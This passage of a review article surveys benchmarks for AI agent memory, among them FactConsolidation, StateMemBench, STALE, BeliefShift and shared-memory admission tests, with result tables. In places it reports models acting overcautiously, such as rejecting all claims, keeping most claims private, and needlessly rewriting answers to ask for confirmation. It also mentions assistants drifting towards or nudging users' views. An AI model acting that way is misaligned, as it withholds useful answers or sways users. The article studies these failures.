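A likely cause is that Hu and colleagues combined edits that were not meant to appear together. One MQuAKE question may rely on India's real capital while an edit made for another question changes it. MQuAKE's maintainers warn of such clashes in one of its subsets, but Hu and colleagues don't say which subset they used. In 50 of the 67 cases, a later statement had overwritten the fact that gives the answer in the key, and in the other 17 it had overwritten a fact earlier in the chain.

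Pakhomov and Nijkamp then ran three systems on all 800 questions. One uses BM25, a keyword search, to pick ten pieces of the list for GPT-4o mini.

| Questions | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | BM25 with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program answers correctly | 642 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| The program misses a reachable key | 78 | 52.6% | 59.0% | 12.8% |
| The newest facts can't produce the key | 67 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
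| The program can't read a needed sentence | 13 | 61.5% | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| All | 800 | 75.0% | 74.1% | 35.6% |

Faulty keys don't explain most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on those 67 questions, despite the drop from 84.7% to 10.4%. Pro gave the program's answer 17 times, the key's answer seven times and some other answer 43 times. If the program's answers counted as correct instead of the key's, Pro's total would rise only from 75% to about 76%. The 67 questions are also unusually hard, since 60 are multi-hop and 37 belong to the longest list. On that list's multi-hop questions, Pro matched the key on only 4 of the 36 that the program had solved and 1 of the 34 whose key the newest facts couldn't produce.

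### What a FactConsolidation score measures

A FactConsolidation score reflects how well a system keeps track of the newest facts and combines them, and to a small extent whether it matches a disputed key by chance. Nearly half of Pro's 200 errors were on questions the program solves, and most of those came from the longest list. This weakness matters because an agent that loses track of current facts in a long record will make mistakes at work. But the score doesn't measure how well an agent judges sources, since the statements have no authors and an agent that rejected "The capital of India is Grosseto" as an obvious error would lose the point.

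*StateFuse* (2026), a paper on shared memory for several agents, shows that the score also doesn't measure whether a system has noticed a conflict. Four methods all scored 97.5% on 282 questions with conflicting facts, although two of them report every contradiction and two report none. One of the methods that report none just keeps the latest statement.

The audit also has limits. The 800 questions come from only four lists with the same sentence templates, so they amount to far fewer than 800 independent tests. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp allowed for this, the plausible range for the program's score widened to 67–93%. They wrote the program's patterns and clue words by hand, and a better program might solve more of the 78 questions with reachable keys. They ran each Gemini model only once. They also tested no memory system that learns or organizes what it stores, so the breakdown may differ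 for products like Mem0.

They also found no question that requires more than applying the last-write rule and combining facts, but this follows partly from how they sorted the failures. Any question whose key appears somewhere in the list had to go into one of the other categories, and all the keys appear in the list.

### Finding the facts before choosing between them

The rule is simple, but models still break it even when they have the right facts in front of them. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the ten most relevant facts for each single-hop question and compared three ways of answering.

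| Method | Average over four lists | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists all matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists all matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from listing the matching facts first. Once the model had a clean list, it chose the highest number almost as reliably as code did. The direct method also used a different prompt and a more random setting, so separating the two steps may not account for the whole difference. Splitting a task can also lower accuracy. On multi-hop questions about the shortest list, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% by itself and 52% when it had to answer one step at a time.

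Other developers have built the rule into the memory. *MemTxn* (2026) changes only which versions of a fact the model can see, which raised F1 scores on FactConsolidation by 17 to 24 points over ordinary semantic search. Such a system does well here because it chooses facts by the same rule as the benchmark.

Outside the benchmark, the rule can make answers less accurate. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, labeled stored facts as current or outdated and deleted the outdated ones before a model answered. With perfect labels, accuracy rose by 19 to 23 percentage points. When about half of the labels were wrong, it fell by about 18 points. A system that reads FactConsolidation's list accurately doesn't face this risk, because the highest number always marks the current fact.

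A mistaken update is also easier to undo if the memory keeps the old value. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client's budget that goes from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user withdraws the increase as an error. A memory that overwrote the first figure can't restore it. Qin and Lu's system keeps each replaced value with a link to its replacement. It recovered the earlier value in every such test, while a memory that overwrites never did. The system can also leave a conflict between two values unresolved until a later message settles it. FactConsolidation gives no credit for recovering an old value or for leaving a conflict unresolved.

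### Where the most recent statement is wrong

A benchmark can be designed so that the last-write rule fails. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built StateMemBench around simple programs they call lazy readers. One returns the most recently mentioned value, another returns the most frequently mentioned value, and a third repeats a stated total without recalculating it. Each scenario starts as a list of events, such as a new rule or a changed amount. A program replays the events to compute the right answer, and the scenario counts as a trap if at least one lazy reader gets it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turns the events into a long conversation.

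In one scenario, a user orders ten snack packs a week and later says that two weeks' worth is 20. Several sessions later, the user cuts the weekly amount to seven. When asked how many packs a two-week trip needs, an agent should answer 14, even though the most recent two-week total the user stated is 20.

StateMemBench has 322 questions in 234 conversations about shopping, personal finance and research projects. The scorer distinguishes the outdated answer from other wrong answers. The table compares StateMem, a memory method that Fan and colleagues designed and ran here on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with two models that were given the whole conversation.

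| What can mislead the reader | Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 Nano | StateMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emphatic decision that no longer applies | 116 | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| A total whose inputs have changed | 72 | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| A rival value that comes up more often | 51 | 6% | 57% | 22% |
| Several of these at once | 44 | 9% | 11% | 27% |
| A later remark that should change nothing | 39 | 64% | 62% | 87% |
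| All | 322 | 15% | 28% | 36% |

These scores are low partly because Fan and colleagues kept a trap only if a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell for it in at least three of five attempts. They kept the 39 stability questions, in which a later remark should change nothing, only if Haiku usually answered correctly, so those were bound to look easier. They also turned the models' reasoning off and tested no leading model. StateMem also has an advantage because it follows rules meant to counter these same traps.

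A longer prompt closed much of the gap. On 60 sampled questions, DeepSeek with Mem0 scored 28%. It scored 57% when it also saw the conversation and had to summarize the relevant parts first, and 72% when it had to trace each value through the conversation and recalculate totals. This fits Reddy and Challaram's finding that models do better if they set out the evidence before they choose.

StateMemBench therefore requires more than the last-write rule, but not much judgment between sources. In the snack-pack conversation, the total of 20 was right when the user gave it, and then the plan changed, so this is an update rather than a revision in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense. The agent is also told how the weekly amount and the total are connected, whereas in STALE it has to infer such connections.

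### LongMemEval and LoCoMo

Two older benchmarks test memory for ordinary conversations. One of them, LongMemEval, has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. According to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), the questions cover five abilities, including updating knowledge and declining to answer when information is missing. In an example of an update from Qin and Lu, a user reports a best time of 27:12 for five kilometers and months later mentions a best of 25:50 in passing. The newer time is correct, but an agent could choose it without checking the dates, since a personal best can only get faster.

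LongMemEval has 78 update questions, for which the correct answer is the later value. Yang (2026) points out in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* that these questions test only whether a system finds the latest fact, not whether it has removed the old one. Removal matters when a user has changed a password or the law requires a company to delete a record.

The rule still isn't enough to answer these questions. On 45 of them, Reddy and Challaram's method of listing candidates and taking the newest got 26 right, against 29 for answering directly. That difference is too small to mean much, but the method's large gain on FactConsolidation had disappeared. Facts in ordinary conversation have no serial numbers, and the agent first has to recognize that two remarks concern the same thing.

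Errors from overlooking a fact can also be mistaken for errors from using an outdated one. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the relevant LongMemEval sessions, and it failed 36 of 306 questions. Two judge models agreed that 16 of these failures came from using outdated or incomplete information. In one, the user had three fish tanks but had mentioned one only once, and the model counted two. None of the facts about the tanks had changed.

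LoCoMo's conversations run to about 300 turns over as many as 35 sessions. Its questions test whether an agent can recall facts, combine them or put events in order, and Fan and colleagues found none that requires replacing an old value with a new one. Some questions can't be answered from the conversation. Given the full text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 87% of the simple recall questions right but only 30% of the unanswerable ones.

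### The six checks applied

| Check | FactConsolidation | StateMemBench | LongMemEval's update questions | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Yes | Yes, mostly with outdated values | Yes, with outdated values | No |
| Judgment | No, the prompt states the rule | Partly, several rules are needed | Hardly, the later value wins | No |
| Arrival | No | No | No | No |
| Stability | Not separately | Yes, in 39 questions | No | No |
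| Dependence | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Independence | No | Penalizes counting repetitions | No | No |

All four benchmarks supply information bit by bit, but none meets the arrival condition, because the agent gives its first answer only after it has received everything. In StateMemBench's conversations, an assistant confirms the order for 20 snack packs before the weekly amount changes, but that reply is scripted, so the agent under test has no earlier answer of its own to give up.

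The benchmarks meet the dependence condition best, since models can rarely answer correctly without the supplied text. Without the conversations, the models Fan and colleagues tested scored under 1% on StateMemBench, about 1% or less on LoCoMo and about 6% on LongMemEval as a whole. FactConsolidation uses altered facts, so what a model remembers from training is also a poor guide to its answers, except where a disputed answer in the key, such as New Delhi, happens to be true.

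StateMemBench comes closest to testing source independence. In one of its research conversations, a team repeatedly calls one model its reference point and mentions only once that another model now has the better score. An agent that counts mentions picks the wrong model. But the repeated mentions are about the team's habit rather than the score, so the agent never has to work out whether several people are repeating the same report.

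## STALE and memories that later events make obsolete

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out for itself that an old memory no longer applies, whereas in MemoryAgentBench a newer statement about the same fact replaces the old one. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later ask for advice on recovering from a broken leg. If the user then asks for a commute plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling, even though the message about the leg never mentioned it. *STALE* has 400 scenarios of this kind, with three questions each.

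### Conflicts that nobody states

Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. First, the later message, combined with ordinary knowledge about the world, must rule out a belief that the earlier one supported. Second, no message after the earlier one may contain an explicit statement that the belief no longer holds, such as "I no longer cycle."

In a Type I conflict, the earlier and later messages concern the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines another. For example, when a user breaks a leg, their health changes, and the agent has to infer that their commute must change too.

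Both messages were true when the user sent them, so this is an update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, not a revision. The agent has to judge how far the consequences of a change reach, rather than whom to believe.

### How the scenarios were made

Language models wrote the scenarios. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote an old statement about one of 104 attributes, such as bedtime or debt. GPT-5.2 wrote a later statement that undermined the old one without mentioning it, and checked that each pair was plausible, contradictory and subtle enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions. At least one member of the research team then reviewed each scenario and corrected or discarded it if the new statement was too weak or too explicit.

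GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Chat then wrote a short chat around each statement. Chao and colleagues placed the two chats among 48 unrelated ones, which made a history of about 150,000 tokens, and removed any filler that contradicted or continued the story. They also dated the questions so that the new situation still applied. For example, a question about the commute is dated before the leg has healed.

| Probe | Example | To pass, the answer must |
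|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Based on the conversation history, does the user still commute by cycling?" | Recognize that the old belief may no longer hold |
| False premise | "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" | Challenge the premise or acknowledge the new situation |
| Request for help | "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" | Give specific advice that fits the new situation |

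The model answers each question in a separate run, so one question can't give away the answer to another.

### Results from May 2026

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. The Claude result comes from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem* by icedreamc. The last three rows all use GPT-4o mini: by itself, with a memory system called LightMem, and with CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues designed.

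| System | Direct: Type I | Direct: Type II | Premise: Type I | Premise: Type II | Request: Type I | Request: Type II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
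| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| … with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| … with CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but challenged the old belief only 30% of the time when the question assumed it was still true. The other models almost always accepted the false premise. All the models in the table also did worse on Type II conflicts, where they had to connect two different attributes.

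Accepting the premise is sometimes reasonable, because the question that says the user rides every day is also the newest statement in the conversation, and the leg might have healed sooner than expected. The low scores still reveal a weakness, because an answer only has to acknowledge the injury to pass, for example by adding "if your leg has healed" to the maintenance plan.

### Retrieving new evidence without using it

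LightMem extracts facts from conversations and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a question. Chao and colleagues checked whether the new evidence was among the 20 memories it retrieved, and how often the answer failed anyway.

| Probe | New evidence retrieved | Old memory ranked first | Failed despite the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
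| Request for help | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

In one scenario, a user moves from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, LightMem answered that the user had moved. But when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it provided them, with the old Seattle memory ranked first and no Austin memory ranked higher than tenth. LightMem could have resolved such conflicts earlier, when the new evidence arrived. The old memory was among the top three candidates for an update in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged that only 3.3% of those needed one.

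GPT-4o mini failed every false-premise question even without LightMem, when both relevant chats were in its input, so LightMem isn't the only cause of the 99% failure rate. A stronger model might make better use of the same memories.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an obsolete statement in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They took 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench's FactConsolidation and gave a model four statements for each, the newest fact and three unrelated ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete value, although the correct value was still among the four statements and the prompt included instructions on which to prefer.

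The obsolete values in that experiment were often true in the real world, so the models may have preferred what they remembered from training, as some agents did with BAISBench's altered data. That explanation doesn't apply to STALE, because its users are fictional. *EvalMem* (2026) also found that seven memory systems scored an average of 7.3 points lower on a benchmark with changing user states than on LoCoMo, though the benchmarks may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

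### Deciding at writing time what is still valid

CUPMem tries to resolve conflicts before anyone asks a question. When a new chat arrives, a language model extracts what it reveals about the user's current state and files it in one of ten domains, such as health or transport. The system then searches for older memories that the new information might affect, in the same domain and in others. For each one, a model decides whether to keep it, replace it, mark it as stale or record that the current state is unknown.

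In the cycling example, CUPMem would file the broken leg under health, and its search should then find the cycling commute under transport. It would mark that memory as stale but keep it in an archive. Before answering a question, the system checks whether the question assumes something stale, and it answers only from memories that are still active.

Adding CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system is much better at recognizing an outdated belief than at giving advice that fits the new situation. On Type I conflicts, its score for false premises rose from 0% to 78%, while its score for requests rose only from 11% to 32%, less than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without CUPMem.

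Chao and colleagues designed both STALE and the prototype CUPMem, which also gives CUPMem an advantage. They fixed CUPMem's domains before the evaluation and developed them separately from the attributes in the scenarios, but CUPMem checks questions for outdated premises, and a third of STALE's questions contain one.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CUPMem against their own memory method, *TRACE* (unrelated to Guo and colleagues' TRACE), on 60 Type II scenarios with a Qwen model. CUPMem scored 80.6%, their method 58.9% and ordinary retrieval 33.3%. This is good evidence for CUPMem because it comes from a competitor. However, CUPMem used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as their method and nine times as many as ordinary retrieval.

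CUPMem did badly on medical records. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi et al., 2026) compared eight memory systems on MedMemoryBench, a set of questions about long patient histories. CUPMem came last with both answering models, scoring 5.7% with a small Qwen model and 20.4% with GPT-5. The paper's own system scored 37.4% and 52.9%. CUPMem's domains describe everyday life, which may be why it handled clinical details poorly.

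### Are the answer keys right?

A broken leg stops someone from cycling only temporarily. Chao and colleagues time their questions to account for this, but they never ask about the commute after the leg has healed. An agent that deletes the memory of cycling to work therefore gets full marks, even though it couldn't suggest the bike again once the person recovers.

Some Type II conflicts rest on weaker inferences. In one of the paper's examples, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The agent is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday or visiting family. Suppose 1% of Portland residents move to an area with bark scorpions between two such messages, so the odds that the user stayed start at 99 to 1. A move is the more likely explanation only if people who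 have moved are more than 99 times as likely to mention such a scorpion as people who haven't. That is possible, but a sensible agent would ask where the user lives now.

STALE's scoring allows for some of this doubt. An answer to the direct question passes if it recognizes that the old belief is "possibly" out of date. The scoring is stricter for requests for help, where an answer fails if it is "too generic, vague", so an agent that only asked for the user's location might not pass.

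Xiong and colleagues describe other scenarios that vary in the same way. One user is always asleep by 10:30 p.m. but then starts a late shift and gets home after midnight. If the landlord offers a discount for locking a gate at 10:15 every night, the agent should clearly see that the user can't do it. Another user prefers familiar destinations but later describes exploring unfamiliar neighborhoods without a plan. The agent is supposed to infer that a cousin's rigid six-hour tour no longer suits this user, but a few spontaneous outings are weak evidence of a lasting change in taste.

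Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored the answers, seems to be a fairly reliable judge. People agreed with 95.8% of its decisions in a sample of 240. It accepted only two of the 133 answers that people rejected, but it rejected seven of the 42 responses to requests for help that people accepted, so scores on those requests may be slightly too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and belongs to the same model family as the judge, but people agreed with the judge just as often on its answers. However, these people used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer keys are right.

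A larger problem is that the old belief is outdated in every scenario. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that always replied "That may no longer be true" should pass every direct question and every false-premise question. It would fail the requests for help but still score 66.7% overall, almost as much as CUPMem. Chao and colleagues don't report a baseline that follows a trivial rule like this.

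### Newer models and too much doubt

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 400 scenarios. They gave it only short extracts from each history, and it scored 39.5%. The retrieval step found both the old and the new evidence in only about 58% of cases, so this score partly measures retrieval.

Sun and He then added a check on each draft answer. It uses the memories to list what has changed in the user's life, then checks whether the draft fits each change. Checking only the draft's explicit claims would miss some errors. For example, a draft suggesting weekend activities might assume the user still lives in Seattle without mentioning the city. A program confirms that quotations from the history support the change and that the new evidence is later than the old, and a model then rewrites the draft if necessary. This raised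 the score to 73.6%.

They also measured the harm such a check can do. An earlier version lowered accuracy on 72 LongMemEval questions from 86.1% to 72.2%. When nothing had changed, it wrongly marked information as outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of case. The later version reduced this to at most 5%, but it still rewrote 80% of the answers that involved no conflict, mostly to ask the user for confirmation. A variant without these confirmation questions rewrote only 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. The two variants score almost the same on STALE, although users would surely notice the difference.

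Scores also depend on the software around the model. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% on Type II conflicts with ordinary retrieval and 88.8% with their method. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on Type II when it read the full history, but the comparison is loose because the judge also differed. Neither group tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Following a user's opinions in BeliefShift

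STALE mostly concerns the facts of a user's life. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether an assistant keeps up with a user's opinions. An assistant should notice when new evidence has changed a user's mind. Without new evidence, it should not drift towards the user's views or nudge the user towards its own.

BeliefShift has 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Annotators rated the user's position after each conversation on several scales from −1 to 1. The model reads the conversation, in one setting along with five earlier ones, and predicts these ratings. After a conversation with new evidence, its revision accuracy is

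1 − (distance from prediction to new position) / (distance from old position to new position)

If a user's support for a treatment rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model predicts 0.5, it scores 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. With access to earlier conversations, GPT-4o had the highest revision accuracy (0.83) but a low score for resisting drift (0.61). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 for revision accuracy and 0.81 for resisting drift. Myakala and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between adaptability and stability in models.

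The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Among the other six models, those with higher revision accuracy generally resisted drift better. The drift score is also flawed because it falls when the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's position. A model loses points for correctly following a slight move, and every model gets a perfect score if the user's position doesn't move.

Another measure, the evidence sensitivity index, is more useful. It is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved by more than 0.15, minus the same share for conversations without new evidence. A model scores 0 if it always changes its estimate or never does. Of three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19.

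Even this index can't show whether an assistant influences people, because the models only read finished transcripts. The test also doesn't measure how well a model weighs evidence, because the correct answer is whatever the user believes. A model that accurately reports a user's mistaken view of a vaccine gets full marks.

### The six checks applied

| Check | STALE | BeliefShift |
|---|---|---|
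| Disagreement | Yes, but only by implication | When users contradict themselves |
| Judgment | About consequences, not sources | Hardly, the user's current view counts |
| Arrival | No | Across separate predictions |
| Stability | No | Yes, when there is no new evidence |
| Dependence | Strong only for requests for help | Mostly |
| Independence | No | No |

STALE tests judgment that the last-write rule can't replace, since an agent must first recognize that a message about a leg affects a memory about a bike. But the later message always takes precedence, and the agent sees both messages before it answers any questions.

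The test would be more demanding if the agent had to plan the user's commute before the accident, after it, and again once the leg has healed, because it would have to remove the bike from the plan and later restore it. In a matching scenario, the user's brother could break his leg instead. The plan should then stay the same, so an agent that doubts every old memory would lose points.

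## Tests of whether agents mistake copies for independent reports

Five news sites that print the same press release are dependent sources, so they count as one piece of evidence, like the manager's message and the colleague's copy of it in the outage example. The copying was known in that example, but an agent usually has to discover it.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these copies were agency stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, since the sample left out most of the collection it was drawn from and the search missed reworded copies.

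### How shared errors reveal copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to detect copying from the data alone. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only source 1 is right throughout. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added mistakes of its own. (MSR is Microsoft Research.)

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Majority |
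|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | Right |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wrong |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | Right |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | Wrong |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Wrong |

A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct value, because independent sources often agree on the one true value but seldom pick the same one of many false values. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, an error can take 100 equally likely forms, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources then make the same mistake with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004, while a copier and its original do so with probability of about 0.16. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, and each shared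 correct value multiplies them by 1.2. Sources 3 and 4 share three mistakes, while sources 1 and 2 share none.

This reasoning requires knowing which values are mistakes, so Dong and colleagues estimate the copying and the correct values together, in repeated rounds. Their program starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. In each round, it estimates which sources copied, uses that to choose the most likely values, and uses those values to estimate each source's accuracy. At first it chooses BEA as Carey's employer, but by the fourth round all five employers are correct. They also tested it on author lists from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books that they could check against the cover, a majority vote was right 71% of the time. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for the stores' accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%.

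The method needs many entries from each source. An agent that reads five pages to answer one question has only one value from each, so it must rely on other clues, such as the wording or a record of where each page got its information.

### Three reprints of one story

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat reprints as confirmation. They made up 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

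| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three outlets, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 0% |

A reprint can be weak evidence if editors check stories before running them, so accepting somewhat more claims from three outlets than from one is defensible. But the two smaller models accepted far more claims from three outlets than from a single report, even when a note said that all three had reprinted the same wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It had accepted claims from a single report in 64% of cases, but with the note it accepted none, even though the three reprints still amounted to one report. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

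### What agents admit into a shared memory

A team of agents can also produce its own copies. One agent stores a claim, another reads it and stores a restatement, and a third finds two entries that agree. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this false corroboration and treats two records as independent only if they share no original source. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB) to measure the problem. For each claim an agent proposes, an admission method must admit it to the shared memory, request more evidence, keep it private or abstain.

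The static half, CPB-Static, has 1,200 episodes, each with six agents whose observations are fixed in advance. Li and colleagues took the material from fact-checking datasets, chains of replaced facts, and Wikipedia articles that cite either the same document or different ones for the same statement. Under the answer key, a supported claim should be admitted only if it has two independent sources, and three articles that cite one report count as one source. On the 400 test episodes, Claude Opus 5 admitted 8% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23% to 29% for three smaller models. Much of Opus's low rate came from general caution. It kept 54% of all claims private and chose the action in the key only 41% of the time, slightly less often than the smaller models.

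In the live half, CPB-Live, six agents work for six rounds on fictional events. In one episode, the first agent reads in a document in round 2 that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while the second agent reads in another document that the board appointed Maro Dain. In round 4, a fourth agent receives an official register that confirms Kyle's appointment. After the last round, a model given only the shared memory answers a question about the appointment.

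Other episodes give one agent two documents at once. The second is a verbatim copy of the first, a reworded copy or an independent report. The table shows how often the claim entered the memory when it was false and when it was true, averaged over the models tested. Each cell is based on 20 or 40 runs.

| Admission method | Verbatim copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent report: false / true |
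|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything proposed | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Majority of cited sources | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| Language model decides | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Require an official source | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Two sources, after merging similar wording | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Two sources, after merging texts with the same meaning | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
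| Two sources, with the real origins known | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

The third row does not show how much the models differed. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B each admitted all ten false claims backed by a verbatim copy and nine of the ten backed by a reworded copy. Llama 3.1 8B admitted two with verbatim copies and four with reworded ones, and Claude Opus 5 admitted none with verbatim copies and one with a reworded copy.

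Comparing wording catches verbatim copies but not paraphrases. When Metales and colleagues tested this on news, their detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 600 versions reworded by three language models. A second test, which checks whether an article adds new names, identified most of these rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on a shared source. Paraphrases written by a model may therefore be easier to detect than the copies an agent encounters in practice.

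Requiring an official source stops every copy in the table only because the copies are labeled "web text". When Li and colleagues labeled the reworded copies as register documents, this method accepted 35 of 40 false claims.

Even the method that was given the real origins admitted 95% of the false claims with independent support. This is a minor fault because, by the calculation above, independent sources seldom make the same mistake, so such claims should be far rarer in practice than in a benchmark that creates them on purpose. A more practical worry is that sources with separate recorded origins may not be independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that two sensors can share environmental noise, and two documents can rely on a source that nobody recorded.

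The late confirmation in CPB-Live is a weaker test of revision than it could be, because none of the admission methods used the agents' options to contest, demote or replace entries. All 1,695 false entries therefore stayed in memory, at best alongside a true one. The answering model repeated the false value in 98% of cases when memory held one false entry and no true one, but gave only the false value in 15% when a true entry was also present. The 98% figure isn't evidence of gullibility, because the prompt described the entries as vetted and told the model to use nothing else.

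### When one source should be enough

CPB-Static's two-source rule resembles a common newsroom practice, and Zhao and colleagues also required two separate origins in their test of search agents. But the rule ignores how reliable the sources are. In *Data Fusion* (2015), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give each source a weight that depends on its accuracy *A* and the number *n* of equally likely wrong values:

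weight = *nA* / (1 − *A*)

With five possible wrong values, a source that is right 97% of the time has a weight of 162. Sources with accuracies of 60% and 40% have weights of 7.5 and 3.3. If those two independently agree on a different value, their weights multiply to 25, so the 97% source is still 85% likely to be right. A rule requiring two sources would accept the weaker sources' value and hold back the more likely one. If the two agreeing sources were each 80% accurate, their combined weight would be 400, and their value would be 71% likely to be right.

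The rule is sensible if an agent knows little about its sources' accuracy and a false entry would do more harm than a delay. Otherwise the agent should also weigh the sources' accuracy, but CPB-Static's answer key gives no credit for doing so.

A strict count can also discard real evidence, because two reports from one source may have partly separate errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, created cases with two sources that each send three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. When all three reports from a source agree, they are worth between one and three independent reports, depending on how strongly their errors are linked:

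| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 |

Shao and colleagues told models how the reports were related, and in some runs also told them to count only the first report from each source. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and the average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose from almost zero to 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction reduced this distance by 0.030 with exact copies and increased it by 0.030 with independent errors. A benchmark that rewards counting each source once would give a perfect score for following the instruction in both situations.

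### Conflicts that disappear between agents

Copies make agreement look stronger than it is, and dividing work between agents can too, by hiding disagreement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, a company's revenue might have one value in some folders and another in the others. The agents had to report problems in the documents, and passed if they flagged the discrepancy, compared the figures correctly and called for someone to reconcile them.

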